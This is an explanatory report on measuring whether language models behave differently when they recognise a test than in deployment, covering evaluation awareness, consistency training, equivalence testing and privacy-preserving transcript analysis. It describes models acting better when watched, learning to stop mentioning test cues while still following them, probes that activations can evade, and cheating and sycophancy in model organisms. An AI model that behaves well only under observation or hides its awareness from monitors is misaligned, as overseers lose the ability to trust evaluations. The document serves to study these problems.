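# Measuring whether an AI model behaves the same when it is not being tested

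## Why the difference cannot be observed directly

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test each model before they release it. They give it tasks, review what it writes and does, and count how often it deceives, cheats or helps with something harmful. They use those counts to predict how the model will behave in deployment, when people use it for real work. The prediction fails if the model can tell a test from deployment and behaves better in the test.

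Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The awareness is verbalized when the model states it in its answer or in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering). Unverbalized awareness affects the model or shows up in its internal activations without appearing in the text.

A model can internally register that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models, that direction separated real users' messages from benchmark questions, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the direction may partly track topic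 and style, which also differ between users' messages and benchmark questions. Each model then answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times, and a grader (another language model that labels transcripts) found no stated awareness of testing in at least 93.9% of any model's answers. The models also weren't reliably more likely to mention testing when their activations looked more test-like along this direction. The rank correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction gives.

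Even so, a model's stated awareness of being tested can be enough on its own to spoil a test. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, is an apparent example of a model acting on its awareness of being tested. During safety tests, the model sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. Anthropic's researchers adjusted its activations to weaken whatever represents being tested, left the tasks unchanged, and found that the rate of misaligned responses rose on some of them. Presumably, recognizing the tests had been holding those responses back. This evidence is only suggestive, because such an adjustment can also disturb other things in a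 model.

The direct way to measure the size of the effect in a given model would be to compare what the model does in tests with what it does when nobody observes it. Researchers cannot make this comparison, because if they can study a transcript, some system recorded it, and the conversation was therefore observed.

The question can still be asked in a weaker form because a model has no information beyond its training and its input. A server log leaves no mark in the prompt, and a recording that the model cannot detect cannot change its behaviour. "Unobserved" can therefore only mean that the model does not think anyone is testing or watching it. Experimenters decide whether a conversation is a test, but they do not control what the model believes about it (in whatever loose sense models have beliefs). The model may mistake a real user's odd request for a test, or a well-made test for real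 use, and its text is a poor guide to whether it has made either mistake. Any claim about conversations that nobody logs assumes that the model cannot distinguish them from logged ones.

The observation gap is the rate of an unwanted behaviour in deployment minus its rate in tests on the same tasks. A positive gap means the model behaves worse when it is not being tested. Developers now try to remove this gap through training, which makes it harder to check, because any check they set up is another test and may resemble the training.

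### Unawareness and invariance

A model will show no gap between its behavior in tests and in deployment if it cannot distinguish the two, or if it can but acts the same in both. Developers use different methods to pursue these two outcomes.

Evaluators try to keep a model unaware that it is being tested by making tests more realistic and removing the signs that give them away. They have to fool the model every time, which gets harder as models detect fainter signs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al., 2026) points out that deleting a single phrase is often not enough because the signs can be spread across a whole text, and that current tools cannot reliably remove them from a model's internals either.

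Invariance training is any training meant to make a model's behaviour independent of whether the model thinks someone is observing it. It aims to make the model behave as usual even when it recognises a test, rather than to keep it from recognising the test.

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks staged, then does exactly what it would have done anyway. A researcher trying to build undetectable tests would count this as a failure, while one training the model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test would count it as a success, and a convenient one because the model still reports what it noticed. Claude Opus 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic found that it mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, yet when researchers weakened its representation of being tested, it mentioned them less often and its rate of misaligned responses hardly changed. This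 could be because the model's behavior doesn't depend on whether it suspects a test, or because the intervention suppressed the mentions but left the underlying recognition mostly intact.

### How invariance training works

Most of the published work on the training methods concerns sycophancy, a similar but simpler problem. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", language models tend to shift towards B. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without such a cue. To apply it to evaluation awareness, a developer would treat the signs of a test as the cue. The sycophancy experiments are only an imperfect analogy for this, because the signs of a test, unlike a suggested answer, are not usually a visible string of text.

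Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works by imitation. Irpan, Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a sum. The developer gives the model a clean prompt, "What is 2+2?", and saves its own response, "4". The developer then wraps the question in a cue, such as the remark that a math expert usually answers 5, and fine-tunes the model to produce the saved response to the wrapped prompt. In symbols, for a saved response $y$ and a wrapped prompt $x_{\text{wrapped}}$, the training minimises

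$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The target is the entire response, including any reasoning in it.

Activation consistency training (ACT) moves the same idea inside the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it after a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran the model on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations, at every layer and every position of the prompt, with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, against 49% without the swap. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations unaided. It minimises the squared distance

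$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the vector that the model carries at token position $t$ after layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ marks the frozen original model. Matching every position made training unstable, so they matched only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. BCT did far better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded an average of 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, 75.5% compared with 88.3%.

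Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which Imran and colleagues proposed, constrains much less. The developer picks one outcome, for instance whether the final answer is the cued option, and samples many responses to each version of a prompt (128 in their experiments). Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ shows the outcome and 0 if it does not, $p_x$ the share of responses to the cued prompt that show it, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share on the reference prompt. Each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

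$$r_i = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p_x).$$

If the model picks the cued option in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and a response that does not follow it gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The formula does not use what the reasoning mentions. The method also does not need a prompt free of cues, because the reference can be an average over many versions of the prompt. This matters for evaluation awareness because no one can guarantee that any version of a test is free of signs that it is a test.

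Another approach uses no paired prompts. Developers write, or have a model write, many documents about an AI system that cooperates with its evaluators. When this system suspects a test, it behaves as it would if it didn't, because the evaluators need to learn what it does in deployment. The developers then fine-tune the model on these documents using ordinary next-word prediction, hoping it will take on the disposition they describe.

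### Silence in place of invariance

BCT's target response comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Training on that response penalises both following the cue and mentioning it. A model could learn to stop mentioning the cue more reliably than it learns to stop following it.

Imran and colleagues tested for this on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the models with one type of cue, a short argument for a wrong option that the user claims to have read somewhere. They then evaluated them on that type and five others, using multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Their main measure, the switch rate, is the share of questions on which adding the cue changes the model's answer to the cued option.

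Both methods lowered the switch rate on the trained cue, and BCT lowered it more. On the five other cue types, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For GPT-OSS-20B, only RMCT lowered the average switch rate across those five. BCT made that model more susceptible to one of them, a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, and this cancelled its gains on the others.

They then counted how often the response mentioned the cue, using only the questions where the cue had switched the answer. After BCT, mentions fell substantially in both models, both on the trained cue and on average across the other cues. After RMCT, mentions fell significantly only for GPT-OSS-20B on the trained cue, and that model's average for the other cues rose. In a control run of BCT where both prompts were clean, mentions stayed near their original level, so the drop comes from matching cued prompts to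 clean ones rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The fall in the mention rate may be an artefact. On hard questions a model sometimes picks the cued option by chance, and in those cases nobody would expect it to mention the cue. If training removes real cases of cue-following, these chance matches make up more of what remains, and the mention rate falls even if the model is just as likely to mention a cue it follows. But this explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B badly, because on the untrained cue types BCT left the average switch rate about the same and mentions still fell. The count of mentions also included oblique references that someone monitoring the model would probably miss, so the practical loss may be smaller than the measured one.

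RMCT used only 64 training questions, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 samples, against 4,096 training examples for BCT. Its advantage is also somewhat uncertain, because the effect was smaller when Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reran it with the original training code and settings in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta is an author of both papers). The switch rate on the trained cue fell from 0.650 to 0.362 in the rerun, whereas the original run's logs record 0.141 and 0.132 in two evaluations. The effect may have been smaller because a run of 16 training steps varies a lot by chance.

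The BCT result suggests a similar problem for evaluation awareness. If a developer trains a model to behave the same in tests and in deployment, and the model then stops mentioning tests, the training may have worked. But the model may also still recognise tests and behave better in them, having learned only not to mention them. In that case, the developer would have lost one of the few signals that could have revealed the problem.

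### Consistency that stays close to the training data

Training can also remove the gap on prompts like those used in training but not on others. Gupta and colleagues used BCT, ACT, RMCT and a fourth method, which matches attention patterns, to train Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data. The cue always came before the question in training, and they then moved it to a different position.

When the cue was in its trained position, every method removed most of its pull towards wrong answers. When it was at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of that pull in both models, and BCT left Llama following the cue more than before training. RMCT on Llama lost the least effectiveness. The original papers on the four methods tested the cue only in its trained position, so their evaluations could not have shown these differences.

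Their analysis of the models' internals suggests why. A small set of attention heads carries the cue to the answer, and it still did so after training. Resetting those heads to their values on the uncued prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors. The training seems to have weakened the signal without removing the pathway that carries it. It also reduced the influence of cues that named the correct answer about as much as that of cues that named a wrong one. A similarly indiscriminate fix for evaluation awareness might produce a model that disregards true and relevant facts about its situation, for example that the database it is working on is a disposable copy.

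These are small models giving one-letter answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the results raise a fairly general concern about invariance training. If a developer builds training pairs by adding and removing an obvious sign of a test, then checks the result on new pairs built the same way, the measured gap will probably close. The model may still respond to subtler signs, such as a file system that is too tidy or a temptation that arrives too conveniently. A capable model might even recognise the consistency check and behave consistently during it.

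### Consistent misbehaviour

A model that truly behaves the same in all settings can still behave badly. Irpan and colleagues noted that their methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and that otherwise the methods could train it to be consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they kept only the prompts where the model had refused the undisguised request.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when the assumption fails. They applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The outcome depended on the flaw. In models that cheat on their tasks to score well, ACT lowered the rate of misbehaviour by 55 percentage points on average and BCT by 49. In models with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad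 advice had produced broader misconduct, both lowered it by about 17 points. In sycophantic models, the rate rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, though chance could explain the BCT count.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to cheating being brittle. It takes many forms, and a little pressure towards consistency disrupts it. Sycophancy follows a stable pattern of validation and praise. The models already showed this pattern in their responses to clean prompts, so training on those responses reinforced it. The harm was concentrated in base models, which have had no instruction training. In a comparison of Llama versions, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base models and left it unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. A company applying invariance training late in development might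 therefore see little of this harm. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, remains untested, but Africa and Mani expect it to be a coherent flaw like sycophancy, which would mean that training could reinforce it too.

The effect of closing the observation gap depends on which condition serves as the reference. If developers make behaviour in tests more like behaviour in deployment, a model that misbehaves when deployed will start to misbehave in tests. This is unpleasant but useful, because the tests then show the misbehaviour and ordinary safety training can address it. If developers instead try to spread the good behaviour from tests into deployment, they cannot observe whether they succeeded. In either case the gap can reach zero while misbehaviour stays common, so a reported gap means little without the rates of misbehaviour used to calculate it.

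### The evidence that is available

Developers can only measure the difference indirectly. They can run a grader over real deployment conversations, with protections that keep employees from reading users' messages, and compare the rates it finds with those from tests. They can also replay real conversations up to a user's message and have another model write the next response, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Both methods use real users' requests, but neither shows whether the model believes it is being tested. A third method is to sort transcripts by whether the model mentions being tested and compare its behaviour in the two groups, but this misses awareness that the model doesn't verbalize. Finally, developers can use a counterfactual probe, which changes what the model appears to believe about being tested while keeping the task fixed. They do this by editing the model's chain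 of thought or by adding a steering vector, a direction in its activations that strengthens or weakens a concept. Counterfactual probes act directly on the apparent belief, but they may also change other things.

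## Defining the gap and the standard for calling it closed

Let $x$ be a task and $c$ the context in which a model meets it, either a test ($T$) or deployment ($D$). Let $Y = 1$ if the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour and $Y = 0$ if it does not. Write $r_c(x)$ for the probability that $Y = 1$ when someone gives the model task $x$ in context $c$. The observation gap is then

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_D}\big[\, r_D(x) - r_T(x) \,\big],$$

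where $P_D$ is the distribution of tasks in deployment. The average weights tasks by how often users bring them. A model that changes its behaviour only on puzzles that no user ever asks about has no gap.

The definition must separate the task from its context, and where to draw the line is partly a choice. A suspiciously convenient password file could belong to either. If it counts as part of the task, it appears in both contexts, and any suspicion it arouses in both adds nothing to the gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used this distinction in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It collected transcripts from its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks in its testing environment. If a model suspects a test more often there than in the original transcripts, the environment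 is the likely cause, since the tasks are roughly the same, though the summaries drop some details.

$G$ also does not identify the reason for a difference. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes a model that is only fragile, and errs because of quirks in the test format, from one that pursues different objectives in the two contexts. An evaluator cannot distinguish the two from their behaviour in tests.

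Published measures define the gap differently. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) subtracts in the opposite order, test minus real. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) define a "Safety Validity Gap" as the absolute difference between two contexts. This omits the direction, but they also report signed differences. The direction matters because awareness of a test can make a model behave worse as well as better.

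Their results also show that the size and sign of the gap depend on which prompts represent deployment. They gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings added. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unmodified requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The gap is +4.8 points if the unmodified requests represent deployment and −1.0 points if the requests described as real do. Neither set represents deployment very well, because harmful requests from a benchmark look like a test even without a label, and few real users say that their situation is real.

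### Why raw rates mislead

A developer usually has two numbers to hand, the rate of misbehaviour in a test suite and the rate in production. Their difference is not $G$, because test suites contain different tasks. With $P_T$ for the distribution of tasks in the suite, the raw difference splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_D}[r_D] - \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[r_T] \;=\; G \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{P_D}[r_T] - \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[r_T]\big).$$

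The bracketed term is the effect of task mix, meaning the difference between how the model would behave if tested on deployment tasks and how it behaves on the test suite's tasks.

This term can easily outweigh the gap. Suppose that in tests a coding agent cheats on 1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of tempting ones, where an honest solution is very hard and a cheat is easy. Half of the test tasks are tempting, so the agent's overall rate in tests is 10.5%. In deployment only 2% of tasks are tempting, but the agent cheats twice as often on each kind of task. Its deployment rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 2.8%. The raw comparison therefore makes deployment look nearly 8 points safer, when the true gap is +1.4 points.

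Test suites deliberately include many tempting tasks, because rare behaviour would otherwise take too long to find. The raw difference will therefore often be negative, which is no reason for reassurance. Reweighting the suite's results to match the deployment mix removes the second term if the suite contains every kind of task that users bring. Running tasks from deployment in a test environment removes it more directly.

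### What counts as success

The equivalence margin, $\delta$, is the largest gap that still counts as no gap, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the data. Invariance training counts as successful if the gap was outside this margin before training and is inside it afterwards. The measurement before training matters because a model that never had a gap would pass afterwards even if the training had no effect.

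Reducing how often a model misbehaves is different from closing the gap between its behaviour in tests and in deployment. The table gives three invented outcomes for a model that misbehaves on 2% of tasks in tests and 10% of the same tasks in deployment.

| | Rate in tests | Rate in deployment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Less misbehaviour everywhere | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
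| Gap closed at a low rate | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| Gap closed at a high rate | 9.5% | 10% | 0.5 points |

Halving misbehaviour in both contexts helps users, but the rate in tests is still only a fifth of the rate in deployment. The tests are therefore no more informative for decisions about the next release. In the last row, the tests have become accurate, although users are no better off.

The gap can also fall within the margin just because the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of deployment tasks and never in tests, its gap is only 0.3 percentage points. A 1-point margin would pass this model even though it misbehaves only when it is not being tested. For rare behaviours, the margin therefore has to be a fraction of the misbehaviour rate, and measuring the gap that precisely takes many more tasks.

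One way to choose the margin is to convert it into incidents. Over ten million conversations, a gap of one percentage point means 100,000 cases of misbehaviour that the tests did not predict, which is tolerable if the misbehaviour is mild flattery but not if it is sabotage. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That seems a poor rule for a safety audit, since the amount of hidden misbehaviour treated as negligible would depend on the evaluator's budget.

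### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the two rates, that does not show the gap is closed. The test measures how surprising the data would be if the rates were the same. Unsurprising data may mean that there is no gap, or that there were too few transcripts to detect one. With 500 transcripts in each context and true rates of 5% in tests and 7% in deployment, the test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time. A developer who wanted a clean result could make one more likely by collecting less data.

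The mistake is common. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant result. Machine learning has a similar problem. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published claims that a compressed model, a smaller copy that takes fewer resources to run, performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims had stated a margin in advance. The sample was small and the question only a related one, but the claim that a model behaves the same when deployed is also a claim of equivalence and needs the same kind of test.

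An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to refute that. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), splits the assumption in two:

$$H_1: G \le -\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2: G \ge \delta.$$

The evaluator estimates the gap as $\hat G$, with standard error $SE$, and computes $(\hat G + \delta)/SE$ and $(\hat G - \delta)/SE$. At the 5% level, the data reject $H_1$ if the first number is at least 1.645, and they reject $H_2$ if the second is at most −1.645. Only if they reject both may the evaluator conclude that the gap lies inside the margin. This comes to the same thing as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at its own end.)

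Suppose a model misbehaves in 5.2% of 10,300 deployment transcripts and 5.0% of 10,300 test transcripts on comparable tasks, and the margin is 1 percentage point. The estimated gap is 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.31. The two one-sided test statistics are 3.9 and −2.6, so the model passes. The 90% interval for the gap, −0.3 to +0.7 points, is within the margin.

A gap can pass this test and still differ significantly from zero. With a million transcripts in each context, a gap of a tenth of a point would do both, which means that the gap exists but is small enough to ignore. A gap can also fail both tests if its interval is wide enough to contain both zero and the margin. The study is then inconclusive and should be reported that way, although the shortcut would count it as a success.

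A developer worried only about hidden misbehaviour could drop $H_1$ and test only whether the gap is below $+\delta$. This test is legitimate and needs somewhat less data, but it supports a weaker claim. A model that behaves much worse in tests than in deployment would pass, even though it is not invariant.

It also helps to compare a context with itself. Nayan and colleagues ran harmless prompts under nominally different conditions but kept the text byte-identical. Compliance rates differed by 0.14 points on average and 0.83 at most. An evaluator who finds a gap of that size between tests and deployment may have measured pipeline noise.

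### How many transcripts it takes

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size when the true difference is zero. Adapted to rates, the number of transcripts needed in each context is

$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the base rate of the behaviour, $\alpha$ the error rate of each one-sided test, $1-\beta$ the power (the chance that a model with no gap passes), and $z_q$ the point below which a fraction $q$ of the standard normal distribution falls. Take a 5% base rate, a 1-point margin, 5% error and 90% power. Then $p(1-p) = 0.0475$, both $z$ values are 1.645, and

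$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.0475 \times (3.29)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 10{,}300.$$

The formula divides $\beta$ by two because an estimate can, by chance, fall outside the margin on either side. Singh's version does not divide it, and gives about 8,100 transcripts here. With that many, a model with no gap would pass only 80% of the time. The same error affects Singh's published tables, which list 80% power when the actual power is about 60%.

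Even 10,300 is a best case:

- Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number, to about 41,000 in each context.
- If the true gap is half a point, the estimate has only half a point of room before it reaches the 1-point margin. The number rises to about 34,000, and it grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin.
- If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of transcripts and the margin stays at a fifth of the base rate, the number is about 540,000.

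The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. Fifty conversations from the same user provide less evidence than fifty independent ones.

Pairing can bring the number down. If the evaluator runs each task once in each context, the variation that matters is no longer how often the behaviour occurs but how often the two runs disagree. The formula becomes

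$$n = \frac{p_d\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $p_d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two runs shows the behaviour. If that share is 4%, about 4,300 pairs are enough. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that pairing typically cut the requirement to about a quarter. Audits of behaviour should expect less. Chatbots sample their responses, so a model given the same task twice in the same context will sometimes disagree with itself, and this raises $p_d$. If all tasks carried the same 5% risk and the two runs were independent, pairing would save nothing at all.

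### Equal rates without invariance

The gap is an average, so it can be zero even when behaviour differs, because differences in opposite directions cancel. In an example from Singh, two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by 0.58 points on 1,000 school maths problems. Yet only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on another 8.5%. Likewise, a model could cheat more on coding tasks and flatter less in medical conversations when deployed than in testing, and a single count of misbehaviour would show no gap.

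The stricter property has a name from research on spurious correlations. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if

$$f(W(z)) = f(W(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z',$$

where $W(z)$ is the input as it would have been had the feature taken the value $z$, with everything else unchanged. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, for instance, should not change the sentiment that a classifier assigns to it. Here the feature is the context. As language models sample their responses, the sensible requirement is that the probability of the behaviour stays the same, $r_T(x) = r_D(x)$, for every task and not just on average.

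Ordinary data show each input with only one value of the feature, so nobody can check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues worked out the conditions an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data, which depend on how the data came about. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on how helpful a review is, the predictions must be statistically independent of the feature, provided the feature and the label are linked only through a shared cause or through the text. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes what they write, the predictions must be independent of the feature among cases with the same label.

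Plain independence applies to an audit of misbehaviour, where it would mean that the rate of misbehaviour is the same in tests and in deployment. The conditions that involve a label do not apply, because there is no true label for the model to predict. But an invariant model has to satisfy independence only if both contexts contain the same mix of tasks, because Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the input the feature does not affect is also statistically unrelated to it. Test suites routinely break that assumption.

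Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a more general version that fits better. An invariant outcome must be independent of the feature within each level of a "valid adjustment set", a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between feature and outcome. The task can play this role, so the check becomes equal rates on equal tasks. This requires that:

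- the record of the task captures everything that affects the behaviour and differs between tests and deployment for reasons other than the context itself. If deployed conversations run longer and long conversations go wrong more often, length has to be in the record.
- nothing in the record is a consequence of the context or of the behaviour. A user's fifth message responds to what the model did in the first four, so matching conversations on it can hide part of the gap.

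Checking the wrong condition can mislead, and training a model to meet it can make the model's behavior less consistent. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on product reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Imposing plain independence made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives when the product type shaped the text. Similarly, if the developer of the coding agent above trained it until its raw rates in the test suite and in production matched, the agent would have to behave differently on identical tasks to cancel the difference in the mix of tasks.

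The implication also holds in only one direction. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the feature changes the outcome. Suppose that a model misbehaves on 5% of tasks in each context, so the two rates are equal. If these are the same tasks, the context changes nothing, but if they are entirely different tasks, the context changes the behaviour on 10% of all tasks.

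Evaluators of language models can get around this because, unlike most statisticians, they can run the same task many times with and without the signs of a test and estimate both probabilities. Veitch and colleagues note that real counterfactual pairs avoid the one-way problem. The difficulty is making the deployment version realistic enough to convince the model. The average gap is enough for predicting incidents, but a claim that the model ignores the context also needs results broken down by kind of task.

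### Bounding the gap by information

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between contexts that a model can only partly tell apart. Let $C$ be the context, with test and deployment equally likely, and $H$ everything the model receives during the interaction. The mutual information $I(H;C)$ measures how much $H$ reveals about $C$. It is zero if $H$ reveals nothing and about 0.69, in natural units, if $H$ gives the context away completely. For a harm score between 0 and $B$, the difference in expected harm between the contexts is at most

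$$B\sqrt{2\,I(H;C)}.$$

For a yes-or-no behaviour, $B = 1$ and the difference is $|G|$, provided that the tasks are the same in both contexts. If the tasks differ, they count as information about the context.

The argument has three steps. The context can influence the model's actions only through what the model receives, so the actions carry no more information about the context than $H$ does. If the actions carry little information about the context, their distributions in the two contexts are close. The averages of any bounded score are then close too. This last step requires the same scoring rule in both contexts. Santos-Grueiro's statement of the theorem lets the rule vary with the context, and then the bound can fail because identical actions could receive different scores.

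The bound guarantees a gap below one point only if the information stays below 0.00005. At that level, no method could guess the context correctly more than about 50.5% of the time. The simple direction that Heidari and colleagues found in models' activations separates benchmark questions from users' messages far better than that, though perhaps partly by topic. When the information is above 0.5, the bound rules nothing out, because it allows a gap of 100 points.

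Nobody can compute $I(H;C)$ for real conversations, so Santos-Grueiro substitutes a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the context from the model's activations. The bound extends to activations if the context can affect behaviour only through the ones being probed. But the bound requires an upper limit on how much information about the context is present, and a successful probe gives only a lower limit. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it is too simple for the way the model encodes the context or because it reads the wrong activations. Santos-Grueiro's probe reads the last layer at the last token of the prompt. Those activations determine the next token, but later tokens also depend on other activations.

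Santos-Grueiro's experiments include such a failure. He rewarded two open models for producing activations from which a probe could not guess the context, and gradually raised the training pressure. In one experiment, the context was whether a user's profile said scientist or flat-earther. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy fell to chance about halfway up the pressure scale, but the model kept telling the flat-earther that the Earth is flat until the pressure was near its maximum. In a Llama model, the flat-earth answer disappeared while the probe still beat chance, then returned under stronger pressure. He measured behaviour by the answer to one fixed prompt, so the results show only that the probe's accuracy and the model's behaviour can disagree, not how often they do.

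Other ways of measuring whether a model recognizes a test are just as fallible. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts until models' own answers about whether they were in a test fell below chance, while probes on activations still scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If they had only asked the models, they would have concluded that the information was gone. Probe scores also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) places identical tasks in several test-like and deployment-like framings and finds that the ranking of the models changes with the framing. Averaging over many framings can fix this, but adding more test questions does not.

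## Analysing deployment transcripts while protecting users' privacy

The deployment rate in the observation gap has to come from real conversations, which contain medical worries, unreleased code and other people's names. Users would object to company staff reading these conversations, and staff could read only a tiny fraction of them. Companies have therefore built pipelines in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only totals and short descriptions.

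In December 2024, Anthropic published an early and detailed design in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for learning what people use Claude for. Analysts can use the same steps to count Claude's own misbehaviour if they ask different questions, although the system was not designed for that.

### From conversations to totals

The analyst first chooses which traffic to include. Clio's published results cover individual users on the Free and Pro plans and leave out business customers. The analyst also chooses whether to sample responses or whole conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled Claude's responses at random, which gives long conversations more weight, and sometimes sampled whole conversations, which weights each one equally. If the model misbehaves more often in long conversations, sampling responses yields a higher rate of misbehaviour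 from the same traffic. A comparison between deployment and tests therefore has to use the same sampling unit for both.

Next, software or a model removes identifiers such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Clio combines this with the following step, in which a small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers facets. For an open question, such as what the user wanted, the model must answer in at most two sentences without names or other proper nouns. Other facets are a number or a choice from a list. An analyst measuring the observation gap would mostly use the model as a grader, asking it yes-or-no questions such as whether the assistant claimed to have run a check that it did not run.

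Yes-or-no answers can simply be counted, but open answers need grouping. Clio converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into a preset number of clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps. A larger model names and describes each cluster after comparing 50 summaries from inside it with 50 similar ones from outside to find what is distinctive about it.

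Clio then drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts. Another model removes any remaining cluster whose description contains private information. Analysts receive the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters that are left, along with the tallies. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, nearly all of it for reading them.

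### How accurate and how private Clio is

To check accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics and ran them through Clio. It placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. They attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial data worse. Human reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics omitted some of the user's requests.

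These figures concern what users asked for, so they do not show how well a model detects deception by another model, which is often harder to see than a topic. Detecting deception also requires a much lower error rate. Misplacing 6% of conversations hardly affects a ranking of popular topics, but if a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a thousand, wrongly flagging 6% would produce about 60 false alarms for every real case.

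A model rated the privacy of text from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale, counting text as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The model flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

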